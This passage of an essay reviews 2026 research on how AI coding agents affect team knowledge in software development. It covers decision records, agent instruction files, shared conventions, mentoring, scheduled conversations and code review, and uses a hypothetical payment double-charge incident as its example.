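Few teams keep many decision records. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Detecting Architectural Decision Violations* (Su, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier study of GitHub projects that used them, in which roughly half had five or fewer. AI can draft the records, but architects in a focus group for *What Will Remain Human in Software Architecture?* (2026) insisted that the reasons for decisions require human judgement.

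*Lore* (2026) points out another gap. Decision records cover big choices, such as which database to use, but not smaller ones, such as how one part of the code retries. The paper proposes putting the reasons for these smaller choices in commit messages, the notes developers attach to each saved change, so that they stay with the code. This wouldn't have helped if the colleague had resolved the incident by phone, because there would have been no change to attach a note to.

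Su and colleagues tested whether AI models can check whether code follows such records, using 980 records from 109 projects. The best models were right more than 90% of the time in a sample that experts reviewed. They did worse on decisions that depended on how a company runs the software or on knowledge of the organisation. The models were small and are now out of date, but even a much better model can't confirm from the code alone how a bank behaves.

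*AssumptionMiner* (2026) describes a tool that records the assumptions behind code while an AI model generates it, so no one has to remember to write them down. For the retry, one assumption might be that a payment has failed if the bank hasn't answered. A reviewer who had never heard of the late payments could then ask whether that was true, but might miss it if the tool also listed dozens of harmless assumptions.

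Many teams now write instructions for their agents. Zarzycki (2026), in *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents*, checked 22,854 popular GitHub projects in October 2026 and found the two most common kinds of instruction file in 26.3% of them. A typical project's instructions ran to about 800 words. But 74% of the instructions gave no reason, and only about 11% of the projects with such files cited an incident or other evidence in them. A developer who wants to change a rule against resending payments years later needs to know the reason for it, even though an agent can obey the rule without knowing.

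In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) tested whether instruction files help four coding agents solve 138 tasks from 12 projects. The agents solved about 2.4 percentage points more of the tasks with the developers' own instruction files than with none, but this difference could easily be due to chance. Using instruction files raised costs by more than 20% on average. But the agents did follow the instructions, so the researchers recommend using the files only for what agents need and can't find elsewhere in the documentation.

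For example, the experiment would probably have missed the value of a warning about late payments, because it measured whether the agents' code passed tests. If nobody thought to write a test for double charges, an agent that avoided one would score no higher for it.

Instruction files can also be wrong, and people rarely check them closely. Yang and colleagues examined 2,870 pull requests that changed such files and found no substantive review of the instructions in 71.9% of them. One file contained a rule to use a version of a programming language that didn't exist at the time. The sample included only pull requests on which someone other than the author, or a bot, had commented, so the share without substantive review may well be higher overall.

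In Newman and colleagues' survey, 40% of developers had used better documentation of unwritten knowledge, or seen others use it, to cope with the demands of review. When asked to pick the two most helpful measures, 19% included it. These responses are good reason to try it, but the researchers didn't measure whether it helped reviewers catch more errors.

Writing the lesson down would have been one of the surest ways to prevent the double charge, because the agent, the developer and every later reviewer could have read it. But someone who knew the lesson had to see a reason to record it, and a colleague's question can be that reason. If developers ask each other fewer questions, they may also write down less of what they know.

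### Following shared conventions

Developers may be able to understand code they neither wrote nor asked about if it follows conventions they know. For *Why Johnny Can't Vibe*, Latif, Raihan and colleagues (2026) watched 14 developers in Bangladesh build a small web application with AI tools in about an hour. Midway through, the researchers asked each developer to explain, fix or change part of it. Three who had written the critical code themselves went straight to the right file, and three others couldn't find it.

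Two developers who had typed hardly any of their code were as quick as those who had written theirs. Their agents had used a team "skill", a package of reusable instructions, so the code had a structure the developers already knew. Latif and colleagues found more broadly that tools sold as making expertise less important reward a new expertise in using them, which they call the "competence paradox".

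The evidence on conventions is thin because it rests on two people, and the accompanying survey of 116 developers didn't cover them. Experience may explain part of the difference between these two and the three developers who couldn't find the code. The two who relied on conventions had two and six years' experience, while the other three were all juniors. However, Latif and colleagues write that speed didn't depend on seniority, and one of the three developers who had written their own critical code was a junior.

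The test also favoured conventions, because an hour-old application has no history. Conventions help developers find code and predict how it is organised, but developers can't learn from them why a team made an exception or what a bank did three years ago.

A convention can still protect a team after everyone has forgotten the reason for it. If all the shop's payment requests had to go through one function that first checked with the bank, an agent told to use that function would probably have produced a safe retry. But someone would have had to introduce the convention after the incident, and a later developer might remove the check, thinking it a pointless delay. Conventions borrowed from elsewhere wouldn't reflect what the team learned from the incident. One survey respondent who tried publicly available skills got the wrong folder layout and inconsistent names.

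### Scheduling conversations

Teams can also arrange the conversations that developers used to have when one of them was stuck. Rogelberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic engineering head says Claude Code made employees’ work a ‘lonely experience’* that Fiona Fung, who leads engineering for Claude Code at Anthropic, said working so much with agents could start to feel lonely. The company introduced hackathons and pair-programming lunches. Fung considered both successful and said people learned a great deal from each other, but Rogelberg reports no measurements.

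An Anthropic spokesperson added that pairing used to be about solving a hard problem together and is now increasingly about seeing how a colleague uses the new tools. Developers may learn good ways of working with agents at such lunches, but the late payments probably wouldn't have come up. Two developers who spent the lunch on a real problem in the codebase, such as the timeouts, would have been more likely to mention them.

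The best-measured evidence for scheduled conversations still comes from the sales agents' meetings about difficult calls. A software team could similarly have pairs discuss recent incidents, though nobody seems to have tested whether this helps them review code.

Mentoring gives newcomers a particular person to ask, but AI can make it harder to do well. *Mentorship, Interrupted* (Xing, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examines Google Summer of Code, a programme that pairs newcomers with mentors in open-source projects, using the mentors' mailing list and interviews with 15 mentors and administrators. Mentors used to judge what newcomers understood from their work. Now that AI can produce much of that work, mentors spend more time checking code and enforcing rules about AI, which leaves less time for teaching. One mentor asked contributors why they had made a change and got an AI-generated answer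 back. Another mentor's organisation left the programme because it no longer had the capacity to take part.

Some mentors asked contributors to explain their code instead of trying to prove that AI had written it, which is close to impossible. One mentor would ask why they had chosen their approach and how they had tested it. The answers show whether contributors understand their own changes, and mentors can then teach those who don't. For this reason, Xing and colleagues recommend rules based on contributors' understanding. Their recommendation rests on mentors' experience, since they didn't interview newcomers or measure what newcomers learned.

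The shop's developer would have described the tests with the simulated bank if asked how they had checked the retry. The colleague who remembers the late payments would have spotted the gap in them immediately. Another experienced mentor might at least have asked what happens when the bank is slow but hasn't failed.

Teams can also require a second person to approve every change before it is merged. Newman and colleagues mention that guidelines from OWASP, a software security organisation, and Debian, an operating system project, require human review of every pull request. But reviewers can approve changes as a formality. In the survey, 47% of developers said that, compared with before AI-assisted coding, their reviews more often fell short of the thoroughness they wanted, while 19% said this happened less often. And 62% said reviewing felt less like mentoring. One developer recalled an AI-written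 fix that solved the reported problem but disrupted how nearly everyone viewed their mail, which the team realised only after merging it.

A second opinion is more useful if it comes from someone who knows the code's history. If the shop had sent all changes to its payment code to the colleague who remembers the incident, that colleague would very likely have stopped the retry, as long as they still worked there and had time to read the change carefully.

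The team could also require a short conversation with a colleague before an agent starts work on the payment code. This would come closest to bringing back the question the developer no longer asks. In the survey, 44% of developers said that authors discuss designs with them in advance less than they used to, and 20% disagreed.

### Leaving colleagues time for harder questions

When an AI assistant answers routine questions, experienced colleagues are interrupted less and may give better answers to the remaining questions. One intern whom Ribeiro and colleagues interviewed saw this as a benefit of asking AI. One Google Summer of Code mentor used AI to produce transcripts and summaries, and said that a few years ago they would have struggled to find enough time for mentoring.

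AI saves some people time, but none of these studies measured whether they use that time to answer harder questions. Much of the saved time may go into reviewing code. In Newman and colleagues' survey, 56% of developers said that keeping up with reviews had become harder since AI-assisted coding began, and 22% said it had become easier. Shen and colleagues cite data from more than 10,000 developers showing that the time spent reviewing each pull request rose by 91% in teams that used AI heavily.

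AI reviewers don't seem to have solved this problem. Developers who used AI for review found it slightly harder to keep up than those who didn't, probably because the people with the most to review were the first to try it. If an assistant spared a senior developer six ten-minute questions a week, but agents added four pull requests that each took 20 minutes to review, the developer would save an hour on questions and spend 80 more minutes on review.

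A manager could set aside the saved hour for questions. That would help developers who know they have a hard question, but the question about timeouts looks routine. Of the possible replacements, spare time would have been the least likely to prevent the double charge, because even a colleague with a free afternoon might never have heard about the retry.

The shop could make better use of that free afternoon by putting a rule in an instruction file for its agents. Before changing how the software resends payments, an agent would have to tell the developer to talk to whoever knows the bank best. The team would have to know that payments need this care and keep the person's name up to date, but it wouldn't have to write down everything that person knows. None of these studies tested such a rule, but agents generally follow their instruction files.
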